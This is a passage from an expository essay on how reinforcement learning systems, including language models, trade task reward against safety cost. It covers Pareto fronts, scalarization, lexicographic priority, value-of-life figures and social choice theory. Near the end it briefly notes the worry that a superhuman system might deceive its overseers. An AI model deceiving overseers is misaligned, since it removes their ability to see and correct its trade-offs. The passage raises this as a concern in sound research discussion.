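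Unlike a cost limit, this approach doesn't require anyone to know in advance how safe the system can be. Skalse and colleagues tested it in three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times:

- In a pole-balancing task with an unsafe zone, their value-based algorithm was about as safe as two of the three rival constrained methods and earned more reward than either, while the third rival struggled to stay safe. The other two lexicographic algorithms reduced cost further and earned less.
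- On a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent one step in ten, the value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. The other two earned the most reward, with safety similar to that of two rival methods.
- At a busy road intersection, every algorithm collided about as often as a car acting at random, though the cars still learned to reach their destinations more often.

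Strict priority requires the grid result if reaching the goal carries any extra risk, though other agents here reached the goal with only slightly more cost. Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the algorithms improved the second objective when they couldn't improve the first. For a real car, that would be a poor outcome, because the car would have learned to make progress without learning to avoid crashes, and a designer might prefer it to stop.

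A very large safety weight can approximate strict priority. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions about risky requests that combine text and images. Its reward is a weighted sum of safety, helpfulness and efficiency, minus a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the weights on safety and needless refusal were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers, so the final version uses a much larger safety weight. Each term runs from 0 to 1, so a safety weight above the sum of the other three puts every safe answer ahead of every unsafe one. But the priority isn't strict when it's uncertain whether an answer will be safe. If the safety weight is 10 and the others add up to 1, gains on the other terms can still offset an extra 10 percent risk of an unsafe answer.

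### The objection to strict priority, and slack

With true strict priority, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of a collision outweighs every parcel the robot could deliver. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose infinitely bad outcome violated the continuity axiom, explain what remains without that axiom. A 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner shows that preferences meeting the other three conditions still correspond to expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. Strict priority is therefore consistent, but hardly anyone would accept its consequences, since almost every useful action carries some risk that inaction would avoid.

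Strict priority is also difficult to apply in practice because a program only has estimates of safety, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Without a tolerance, meaningless differences in the estimates would decide nearly every choice, and task reward would almost never count. The convergence proof by Skalse and colleagues requires a tolerance above zero but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which is usually unknown in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the policy's eventual loss of safety is at most τ / (1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 collisions at each decision could add up to one collision.

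The usual reply to the objection is to allow this slack deliberately. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues that lets each objective fall short of its best value by an acceptable amount. Slack makes strict priority workable, but it also brings back an exchange rate. The robot's lowest possible collision rate is zero, so a slack of half a collision a day is equivalent to a cost limit of 0.5, with the same shadow price of 7 parcels per collision. The robot incurs no penalty for extra collisions within the slack, but no number of parcels can justify exceeding it.

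Slack can also make a choice depend on options that the system doesn't take. Suppose the robot must use a single policy every day and has a slack of 1 collision:

| Available policies | Fewest collisions | Most allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (20 parcels, 0 collisions), medium (27, 1), fast (30, 2) | 0 | 1 | medium |
| Medium (27, 1), fast (30, 2) | 1 | 2 | fast |

Removing the careful policy, which the robot wasn't using, makes the robot switch from the medium policy to the fast one. No fixed exchange rate could produce this reversal, because the scores of the medium and fast policies haven't changed.

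Thresholded methods avoid the reversal by measuring safety against a fixed level instead of the best available one. Safety takes priority until it reaches the threshold, and after that only task reward counts. With a threshold of 1 collision a day, the robot chooses the medium policy whether or not the careful one is available. The result is the same as with a cost limit, except that the robot picks the safest policy when none meets the threshold. The designer again has to decide how many collisions are acceptable, which strict priority doesn't require.

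Thresholds are also hard to train with. Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. If the robot is allowed one collision a day, whether it should take a risky shortcut in the afternoon depends on whether it had a collision in the morning, and its current location doesn't show that. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that because of this problem, earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and some never reached the goal. They propose fixes for these methods and an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

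## Pareto methods: finding the possible trade-offs before choosing one

A designer normally has to set a penalty weight, a cost limit or a slack before seeing what the system would do under other settings. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones that decision. It measures each policy's task reward and safety cost separately, and often trains many policies so that someone can compare them on both measures before choosing one.

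Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the usual trial and error with a combined reward as semi-blind, because the engineer sees only a few of the possible outcomes. An acceptable policy may therefore be far from the best one. One team used a single reward to train a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly, with acceptable results. A later team tried several weightings of speed against smoothness, and some of its policies were better than the first team's.

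Hayes and colleagues also object that guessing leaves engineers to make decisions that other people should make. For example, a reservoir may irrigate farms, generate power and flood the houses on its shore, and they think a government should decide how to balance these effects.

Separate scores also make a system's choices easier to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, a single score might show only that swerving would have been 3.451 points worse. Separate scores could show that swerving would have almost removed the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can then dispute the estimate or the decision to put the dog ahead of the vase.

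### One policy or many

Single-policy methods take the desired trade-off as an input and return one policy. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set a weight for each objective and maximizes the weighted sum, but it accepts only policies that, with high probability, do at least about as well as the existing policy on every objective. If a delivery robot now has one collision a day, this rule excludes a policy with two, however many parcels it delivers and however small the weight on collisions. The method learns from records of the existing policy instead of new trials, and the team tested it on hospital data about treating sepsis. The rule limits the damage from badly chosen weights, but the weights still set the exchange rate among the policies it accepts.

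Multiple-policy methods return a set of policies. The simplest train a separate policy for each of many weights, as in the sweeps on the Doom tasks. Pareto Q-learning finds the whole set in one run. For each action in each situation, it stores every combination of future results that no other combination beats. It needs a table of all situations, so it only works on small problems. A third approach gives the weights to a single network as an input, as the self-play driving teams did with their random crash weights.

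Hayes and colleagues recommend a single policy when the user's preferences are known and unlikely to change. Otherwise they recommend a set of policies, because a user whose priorities change can switch to another one without retraining.

### An outcome that no penalty weight selects

Running a sweep over every possible weight might seem certain to find every worthwhile policy, but it can miss some. Suppose a robot can learn three policies:

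| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at weight 0.8 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The moderate policy outscores the idle one only if the penalty weight is below 0.8, and the bold one only if it is above 1.2. No weight meets both conditions, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects the moderate policy. Yet neither of the others beats it on both reward and cost, so it is on the Pareto front of these three policies.

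The moderate policy loses because the first 5 units of cost bring only 4 points of reward, while the next 5 bring 6. A weighted sum can select a middle policy only if the first units of cost bring at least as much reward per unit as the later ones. The delivery robot met this condition, since it delivered 7 extra parcels by accepting one collision and only 3 more by accepting a second. When the condition fails, the front has a dent, and raising the weight makes the system jump from one side of the dent to the other. This may be why the agent in the Doom cave changed its behavior so abruptly, although imperfect training could also explain the change.

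*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared three methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine can reach nearby treasures quickly or more valuable ones slowly. In the version with a dented front, weighted sums had trouble finding the policies inside the dent. Chebyshev scalarization, a rule based on the largest shortfall, found several of them but lost some again during training. Pareto Q-learning found most of the front.

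### Flipping a coin between the extremes

The robot could also flip a coin before each episode and follow the bold policy on heads and the idle one on tails. It would then average 5 points of reward and 5 units of cost, which is one more point of reward than the moderate policy earns at the same cost.

Any two policies can be mixed in this way. If the robot follows policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise, its average results are

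reward = p · R_A + (1 − p) · R_B

cost = p · C_A + (1 − p) · C_B

As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace the straight line between the two policies. The set of possible averages is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points, so its front has no dents. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that no policy can beat the best mixtures on every objective. A designer who allows mixing therefore needs only the policies that weighted sums find, and can mix them to get the rest of the front.

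Two papers make different but compatible claims about whether weighted sums can then reach the whole front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that they can if policies may choose at random. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) states that they recover only the corners. Both claims can hold because a policy can have the best weighted score without being the only one that does. At a weight of 1, the bold policy, the idle policy and every mixture of the two score exactly 0. The coin flip is therefore among the best policies at that weight, but the score doesn't favor it over the others, so training could end at any of them.

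### When a good average is no comfort

The coin flip has the same average cost as the moderate policy, but it incurs 10 units in half of the episodes and none in the rest. Whether this matters depends on whether harm is proportional to cost. If the cost is a fine in dollars, two fines of $5 are as bad as one of $10. If it is a dose of radiation or the speed of a collision, doubling it may do far more than twice the damage.

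Suppose the designer values an outcome at its reward minus a tenth of its squared cost. This formula can apply to the average results or to each episode separately:

| Policy | Value of the average results | Average value of the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 2.5 | 0 |

The coin flip is the best choice by the first measure, called the scalarized expected return, but no better than staying idle by the second, called the expected scalarized return. The two measures are always equal when the objectives are combined with a weighted sum.

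*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the second measure with medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average over all patients. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam, where a policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir could have excellent average results but would be catastrophic for the town below. They conclude that random policies are unacceptable there.

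The designer can still express this concern in a single reward. Scoring each episode as its reward minus a tenth of its squared cost makes the moderate policy best, even when policies can be mixed. But training becomes harder, because the penalty for further cost depends on how much the episode has already accumulated. The first 5 units of cost subtract 2.5 points, and the next 5 subtract 7.5. The robot must therefore keep track of its past costs, as it would under a daily limit on collisions.

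Language models choose their answers at random, so these results apply to them too. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that weighted sums can't reach policies in the dents of the front. That objection has little force for average scores, since random choice fills in the dents, at least if the network can represent the necessary mixtures. The filling-in is itself a reason for concern. Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, and the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

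starting probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose the three policies in the example are three possible answers, equally likely at the start, with a β of 1 and a penalty weight of 1. The trained model gives the bold and idle answers 42 percent of the time each and the moderate answer 16 percent of the time. A user would find it reckless on some days and useless on others.

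Bao and colleagues also object that a high score on one objective can hide a severe violation on another. This argument is stronger because it applies to any finite exchange rate, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. They recommend reporting the scores separately and setting hard limits on the most serious harms.

### Measuring the shortfall from the best possible result

Tchebycheff scalarization, also spelled Chebyshev, can select policies inside a dent. It starts from the ideal point, which combines the best result available on each objective separately. In the example, the ideal point is a reward of 10 at a cost of 0, which no policy achieves. The rule multiplies each policy's shortfall on each objective by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights of 1:

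| Policy | Shortfall in reward | Shortfall in safety | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Idle | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The moderate policy wins as long as the weight on safety is between 0.6 and 2 times the weight on reward. If the rule applies to averages and the robot may flip a coin, the coin flip wins instead, with both shortfalls equal to 5.

The exchange rate under this rule is extreme. The moderate policy's larger shortfall is in reward, so a little more reward would improve its result but a little more safety would not. Under a weighted sum, either would improve it.

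The rule also depends on units. If someone multiplies the rewards by ten, the moderate policy's shortfall in reward becomes 60 and the idle policy's becomes 100, while the bold policy's largest shortfall is still 10, so the bold policy wins. Dividing each shortfall by the difference between the best and worst available results removes the units, but the choice then depends on which policies are available. Suppose the robot could also learn a reckless policy with a reward of 20 and a cost of 20. The ideal reward rises to 20, and the largest shortfalls become 10 for the bold policy, 16 for the moderate one and 20 for each of the others. The bold policy then wins with or without the division, so adding an option that the robot doesn't take has moved the choice toward more harm.

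Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prevent unsafe options from having this effect. They treat safety as a set of cost limits and use the Tchebycheff rule only to balance the other objectives, such as speed and energy use. Their ideal point includes only results that policies within the limits can achieve. They minimize a smooth version of the largest shortfall:

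μ · log Σ exp(λ_i · (V_i* + ι − V_i) / μ)

Here V_i is the policy's return on objective i, V_i* is the best return any safe policy achieves on that objective, λ_i is the objective's weight, and ι is a small positive constant. The smoothing parameter μ determines how much the smaller shortfalls count. As μ approaches zero, only the largest shortfall matters.

Li and colleagues prove that trying every set of positive weights in this formula finds all the points on the safe Pareto front and no others. For any one set of weights, all the best policies have the same results on every objective, so each set identifies one point on the front. This rules out the ties that a weighted sum produced between the bold policy, the idle policy and their mixtures. The proof requires that policies may choose at random and that at least one policy stays strictly within the limits. Li and colleagues leave policies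 that always make the same choice in the same situation to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover a dented front like the one in the example.

Removing the unsafe policies from the ordinary front may not produce the safe front. An unsafe policy might be both faster and more economical than every safe one, so the ordinary front could contain no safe policies. In that case, a designer who computed the ordinary front first and then removed the unsafe policies would have nothing left to choose from.

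Their algorithm also keeps every policy it tries during training within the limits, with high probability. Where it has little data, it assumes high costs and high rewards, so it explores without taking risks it can't yet assess. The upper bound on its gap from the best safe policy shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes about four times as many episodes. A second version explores before anyone has stated a preference and can then compute a policy for any weights without further trials.

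Both versions need a policy that is already known to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based driving controller. The limits apply to expected costs, so a single episode can still exceed them. The theory also assumes a finite set of situations and actions, so it offers guidance for large neural networks rather than a firm guarantee.

### Where the units come back

Keeping the scores separate doesn't remove the problem of scale, because researchers need some way to judge whether one set of policies is better than another. Many use hypervolume, the measure on which MO-MPO beat the weighted sum. With two objectives, it is the area of all the results that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, down to a chosen reference point. Hayes and colleagues note that researchers may choose this point arbitrarily, and the choice can decide the comparison:

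| Reference point | Bold and idle together | Moderate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 0, cost 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Reward −10, cost 20 | 300 | 210 |

The extreme policies add nothing to the hypervolume under the first reference point, because each is no better than the reference on one objective, but they add a lot under the second. Hayes and colleagues also note that one extreme policy can raise the hypervolume greatly even if nobody would use it, while a useful policy close to others adds almost nothing. They prefer measures based on how much users would gain from the set of policies.

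Scale also returns in methods that look for an update to improve every objective at once. The best known is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. If g_R is the direction that raises reward fastest and g_S the direction that lowers cost fastest, each update follows

d = α · g_R + (1 − α) · g_S

with α between 0 and 1 chosen to make d as short as possible. Unless α is 0 or 1, a small step along d improves both objectives by the same number of points. MGDA thus treats a point of reward and a point of cost as equally important, whatever the points stand for.

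Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular and both have length 1. Then α is 1/2, and reward and cost improve equally. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes g_R ten times as long and lowers α to 1/101. Reward and cost still improve by equal numbers of points, but each reward point now represents a tenth of an original point, so cost improves ten times as fast as reward in the original units. Scaling up the rewards therefore pushes MGDA toward safety, whereas it would push training on a weighted sum toward the task. Like training on balanced gradients with equal weights, MGDA can stop wherever it first reaches the front.

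### A range of trade-offs for language models

Training a separate language model for every weight would take a lot of compute. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a method that takes less, called rewarded soups. They trained one copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters. For example, blending 70 percent of the helpful copy with 30 percent of the harmless one gives a new model without further training. In their tests on text and images, such blends came close to the trade-offs of models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. But the percentages are weights on the parameters, so someone would have to test the blend to learn how much helpfulness it gives up to avoid a harmful answer.

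Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that a model trained for one set of weights is often nearly optimal for many others. Their method, PALM, therefore searches for a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting.

PALM first lays out a grid of weightings. It then trains models one at a time, checking after each whether the existing ones are good enough for the rest of the grid. The check works because the best possible score at a weighting between two others can't exceed the corresponding average of their best scores. If the best scores are 2 with all the weight on helpfulness and 1 with all of it on safety, no model can score above 1.5 with equal weights. A model that already scores 1.45 there is within about 3 percent of the best, and PALM can skip that weighting. Finally, it removes redundant models.

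Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks:

| Task | Scores traded off | Weightings on the grid | Models optimized | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| Answer quality | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

In the safety and assistant tasks, each "model" was a way of combining existing models as they wrote an answer, without new training. PALM's portfolios usually had a smaller worst-case shortfall than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM had an advantage because it optimized more models than those methods did before choosing which to keep. But its choice of grid also seems to help, since a version of PALM with an evenly spaced grid and a similar budget generally did worse.

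Evenly spaced weights can mislead. Kim and colleagues asked models from the safety task whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answer at equal weights was almost identical to the answer at one of the two extremes, while the weights PALM produced, about 0.70 and 0.30, gave an answer unlike either extreme. A developer who uses evenly spaced weights for a slider between helpfulness and safety could easily build one on which half the positions produce the same behavior.

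PALM's guarantee applies to the weighted score, so a model can meet it despite a large loss of safety. Suppose a user weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, and the best model scores 1 on both. A model with the same helpfulness and half the safety score gets 0.95, so a portfolio with a 5 percent tolerance could offer it as a substitute. The units of the two scores therefore still matter, because they determine how much safety can be lost within the tolerance.

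### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers disagree about whether the scores need to be kept separate. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that maximizing a single reward could account for all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which quotes the original paper as saying that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues also argue that a method for the general problem will solve the special cases, whereas a method for a special case usually won't generalize.

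Their best argument is that a system has to act, and every action commits it to some trade-off. If the designer's preferences over outcomes meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, a single utility function represents them exactly. The three-policy example supports this, since the formula with the squared cost also produces a single number and selects the moderate policy.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a method for any number of rewards also works for one. They point out that some preferences, such as strict priority for safety, can't be expressed as a single number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a related limit for rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot must circle a building in either direction but never turn back. A reward based only on its position and next move can't make both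 directions optimal without also making it optimal to turn around. Letting the robot remember its direction would solve this, so the result limits the usual kind of reward more than it limits single numbers in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Part of the human brain may put different goals on a common scale, but the exchange rate changes with circumstances, so that food is worth more to someone who is hungry. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a single reward function can take hunger as an input and value food accordingly.

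Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument is more convincing. People disagree about ethics and change their minds, so whoever specifies the reward is unlikely to get it right the first time. With separate scores, an overseer can see which objective the system sacrificed and select a different policy, often without retraining. They give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, but if it tracks the two separately, it could detect that the right trade-off is unknown and ask a person or shut down. They admit that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers anyway.

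The two sides are largely answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what a system needs to act intelligently, and one well-chosen number may be enough for that. Vamplew and colleagues ask how people should choose the number and correct it later, which is easier if they can see the alternatives. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two approaches. It proposes learning several policies even when there is only one reward, such as policies that take different amounts of risk, and letting the user choose among them.

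Comparing policies on a Pareto front helps only with harms that someone has measured. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system with a single score for pollution across a district. The city picks a policy from the front, then looks at a map and finds that the air is worst around a school. No point on the front showed this problem, so the city has to add a separate score for sensitive places and recompute the front.

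Even a complete Pareto front leaves open which trade-off to choose. Three councils could agree on how many more parcels the delivery robot would deliver for each additional daily collision, yet one might allow no collisions, another might allow one a day, and the third might allow two.

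## Grounds for choosing one exchange rate over another

A council that allows the delivery robot one collision a day should be able to explain why it chose one rather than none or two. It could use a figure that regulators already use, ask residents what they would accept, apply a formula that treats both scores fairly, or look for a better measure of harm.

### What regulators pay to prevent a death

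US agencies compare deaths with money when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to lower her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people like her would pay $10 million between them, and on average one fewer would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The calculation only works for small risks. At the same rate, she would have to pay $1 million to remove a one-in-ten risk, which is more than most people have.

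The US Department of Transportation bases its value of a statistical life on wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more, so economists compare pay and death rates across jobs while adjusting for other differences. The department found 15 such studies that used a complete census of US workplace deaths, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It dropped two because their estimates, about $22 million and $36 million, seemed implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to $12.7 million, so the official figure partly reflects a prior view of which values are plausible. A March 2026 update to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) adjusts for prices and incomes, giving $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

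Suppose each parcel is worth $2 to the robot's operator and customers together, and one collision in a million kills someone. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the expected loss from deaths is $14.20 per collision, or 7.1 parcels. At that rate, the careful policy (20 parcels, no collisions) narrowly beats the medium one (27 parcels, 1 collision). With the previous year's value of $13.7 million, the rate would be 6.85 parcels and the medium policy would come out ahead. If one collision in 100,000 is fatal, the rate is 71 parcels. The chance of death per collision, which perhaps nobody has measured, therefore matters far more here than the exact value of a life. Including injuries would raise the rate further.

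A more basic objection is that the workers in these studies received extra pay for accepting danger, while a pedestrian hit by a robot neither chose the risk nor received pay for it. The usual reply is that any decision about safety spending implies some value for a life, and publishing the figure at least lets people see it and apply it equally. The department uses one value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

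Official values are also open to political and legal dispute. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure in sensitivity analyses. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, arguing in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that other agencies use a single value. A month earlier, as Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. It will count only the costs to industry, which gives health a weight of zero in that calculation. A designer who borrows an official figure is exposed to the same disputes,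 though these are public, unlike most penalty weights.

### No riskier than a human

Another outside standard compares the machine with the person it replaces. Engineers say a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it is no more dangerous than a human-driven car. By this standard, the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined were far too lenient. Even under the strictest, a car with a crash rate well above a drunk teenager's would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked.

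Comparing the safety of robotaxis and human drivers is difficult. Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on vehicle safety, explains in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that human averages include drunk drivers, old cars and bad weather, while robotaxis are often new cars on good roads. Demonstrating a lower death rate can take years, and a software update during that time can make the earlier data a poor guide. The result can also depend on whether deaths are counted per mile or in total. Cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more, and if risk per mile falls by 30 percent while mileage doubles, deaths rise by 40 percent.

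Even a correct total doesn't show how harm is distributed or caused, and that pattern may be unacceptable. Koopman imagines that all cars become autonomous and annual US road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. In another of his examples, wealthy passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall in both cases, yet few people would call either outcome safe enough.

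One response is to weight a pedestrian's death more heavily than a passenger's, but Koopman rejects weighting because it lets one group's safety outweigh another's. He would set a separate threshold for each concern, so that doing well on one can't make up for failing another. The cars must be no worse than comparable human-driven ones overall, put no substantial extra risk on any identifiable group, and follow the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to.

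These thresholds are cost limits, so each has a shadow price, and someone still has to decide how strict to make each one. They protect pedestrians from being traded against passengers, which a single total can't do. But the standard doesn't require a car that passes every test to become safer, even if that would sacrifice almost nothing. The standard also needs a human doing the same job as a comparison. It is unclear whether a chatbot that answers a question about explosives should be compared with a chemistry teacher, a librarian or a stranger on an internet forum.

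### Asking the people affected

The council could ask the residents instead of borrowing a standard. A surveyor might offer a resident a choice between 20 parcels with no collisions and 30 parcels with 2, then lower the 30 until the resident finds the options equally good. If that happens at 26, the 6 extra parcels make up for 2 collisions, so the resident's rate is 3 parcels per collision. This rate doesn't depend on how programmers score a parcel. It also comes from comparing whole outcomes, a comparison that is missing when designers build the reward and cost scores separately.

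Such surveys can describe risks exactly and cover options that no market offers. Workers choosing a job, by contrast, may misjudge its dangers, and many other features of the job affect their choice. But answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people would actually do. The US Department of Transportation also notes that surveys haven't consistently found that people will pay proportionally more to avoid larger risks. If a resident would give up 10 parcels to avoid one collision and 12 to avoid two, the first answer gives a rate of 10 parcels per collision and the second gives 6.

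### Treating hand-set weights as evidence

The designer's own weights also contain information about what someone wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward it receives as a clue to the reward its designer intended, taking into account the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β · V)

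where V is the value, judged by the true weights, of the behavior that the written weights produce in those situations. The number β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the designer considered only the fast policy (30 parcels, 2 collisions) and the careful one, and wrote a penalty weight of 6. Any weight above 5 would have produced the careful policy. Suppose also that the true weight was equally likely beforehand to be 3, 6 or 60, and that the designer was choosing between one weight that produces the fast policy and one that produces the careful one. With β at 1, the probabilities of 3, 6 and 60 become 1, 46 and 53 percent. The written weight is strong evidence against 3 but barely helps distinguish 6 from 60.

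This matters when the medium policy becomes available. It scores one point higher than the careful policy at a weight of 6, but 53 points lower at a weight of 60. A robot that takes its reward literally would switch to the medium policy, but one that considers the other possible weights could keep the careful policy or ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on maps of dirt and grass, where a robot had to reach a target. The designer forgot about lava, which covered 5 percent of the test maps. Their robot planned for the worst case among the plausible rewards, and it avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that followed the written reward. It did so even without a lava detector, when lava showed up only as unfamiliar raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrain types. The robot that followed the written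 reward did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The worst-case planner had the harder task of inferring rewards on the raw readings that matched behavior planned from the classifier's labels.

Worst-case planning again makes the result depend on an arbitrary zero point. If the delivery robot measures scores relative to the careful policy, the medium policy scores +1 or −53, so the robot stays careful. If it measures them relative to the medium policy, the careful policy scores −1 or +53, and because its worst case is −1, the robot prefers the medium policy. In both cases, the robot chooses the reference policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results with the average behavior from training, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises,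 such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

More examples narrow the range of likely weights. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines them as evidence about one true reward. If the delivery robot's designer chose a weight for a second street that made the robot prefer the medium policy to the careful one, the true weight would probably be below 7. Together, the two streets would suggest a weight between 5 and 7.

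The central assumption fits the driving teams well, since most of them adjusted their reward weights until the car behaved acceptably. But the method recovers what the designer wanted, so if the designer cared too little about pedestrians, even a perfect inference would reproduce that flaw.

### Why scales without a common unit are hard to combine

The residents will give different answers, so the council has to combine them, much as training has to combine task reward with safety cost. Economists have studied this kind of problem since Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents it as a question about how to get a group ranking from individual preferences, but the "individuals" can also be scores. Arrow's conditions then look like this:

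- The rule gives a consistent ranking of the options, whatever the scores are.
- An option that is better on every score ranks higher.
- The ranking of two options depends only on those two options.
- No single score always overrides the rest.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses only each score's ranking of the options meets all four conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the problem remains even if the scores measure how much better one option is than another, as long as nothing fixes how the unit of one score compares with the unit of another.

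Changing the unit and zero point can turn any two different numbers into 1 and 0, whether they are deliveries of 30 and 20 parcels or of 20.1 and 20. A rule that ranks two options using only their numbers, and gives the same ranking whatever the unit and zero point, therefore can't distinguish a large gain from a small one. It can use only their order, so Arrow's proof applies again.

Every method of combining scores has to give something up. A weighted sum fixes how the units compare, which requires the exchange rate that we were trying to find. Lexicographic priority lets safety override everything else. Normalization drops the third condition, and the effect can be serious. Range normalization divides each score by the difference between its highest and lowest values. With equal weights, it ranks these options as follows:

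| Option (reward, cost) | Score with three options | Score after adding (0, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (7, 0) | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |
| (0, 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (0, 50) | not available | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Adding an option that earns no reward and does great harm changes the winner from the second option to the first. The new option raises the range of the cost from 5 to 50, so the reward needed to offset one unit of cost falls from 2 to 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range causes the same reversal, with the rate falling from about 1.8 to 0.2.

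A designer could avoid the reversal by fixing the ranges in advance, for example by defining the worst possible cost, but that amounts to choosing the exchange rate by hand. A common unit also wouldn't answer every question. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when people's welfare is comparable, the available rules must leave out a range of questions about how it is distributed. A council could know exactly how bad each collision is for each resident and still disagree about whether all the collisions may happen on one street.

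### Bargaining from a fallback

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution works without a common unit for the two parties' gains. Each party's gain from a deal is how much better it does than if they failed to agree, and the parties choose the deal with the largest product of gains. Changing either party's unit multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. Changing the zero point has no effect because the rule uses only gains.

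Suppose the robot's operator cares about parcels and the residents care about collisions. The products for three possible fallbacks are:

| Fallback (parcels, collisions) | Careful (20, 0) | Medium (27, 1) | Fast (30, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 12 × 2 = 24 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| 15, 10 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 12 × 9 = 108 | 15 × 8 = 120 |
| 0, 2 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 27 × 1 = 27 | 30 × 0 = 0 |

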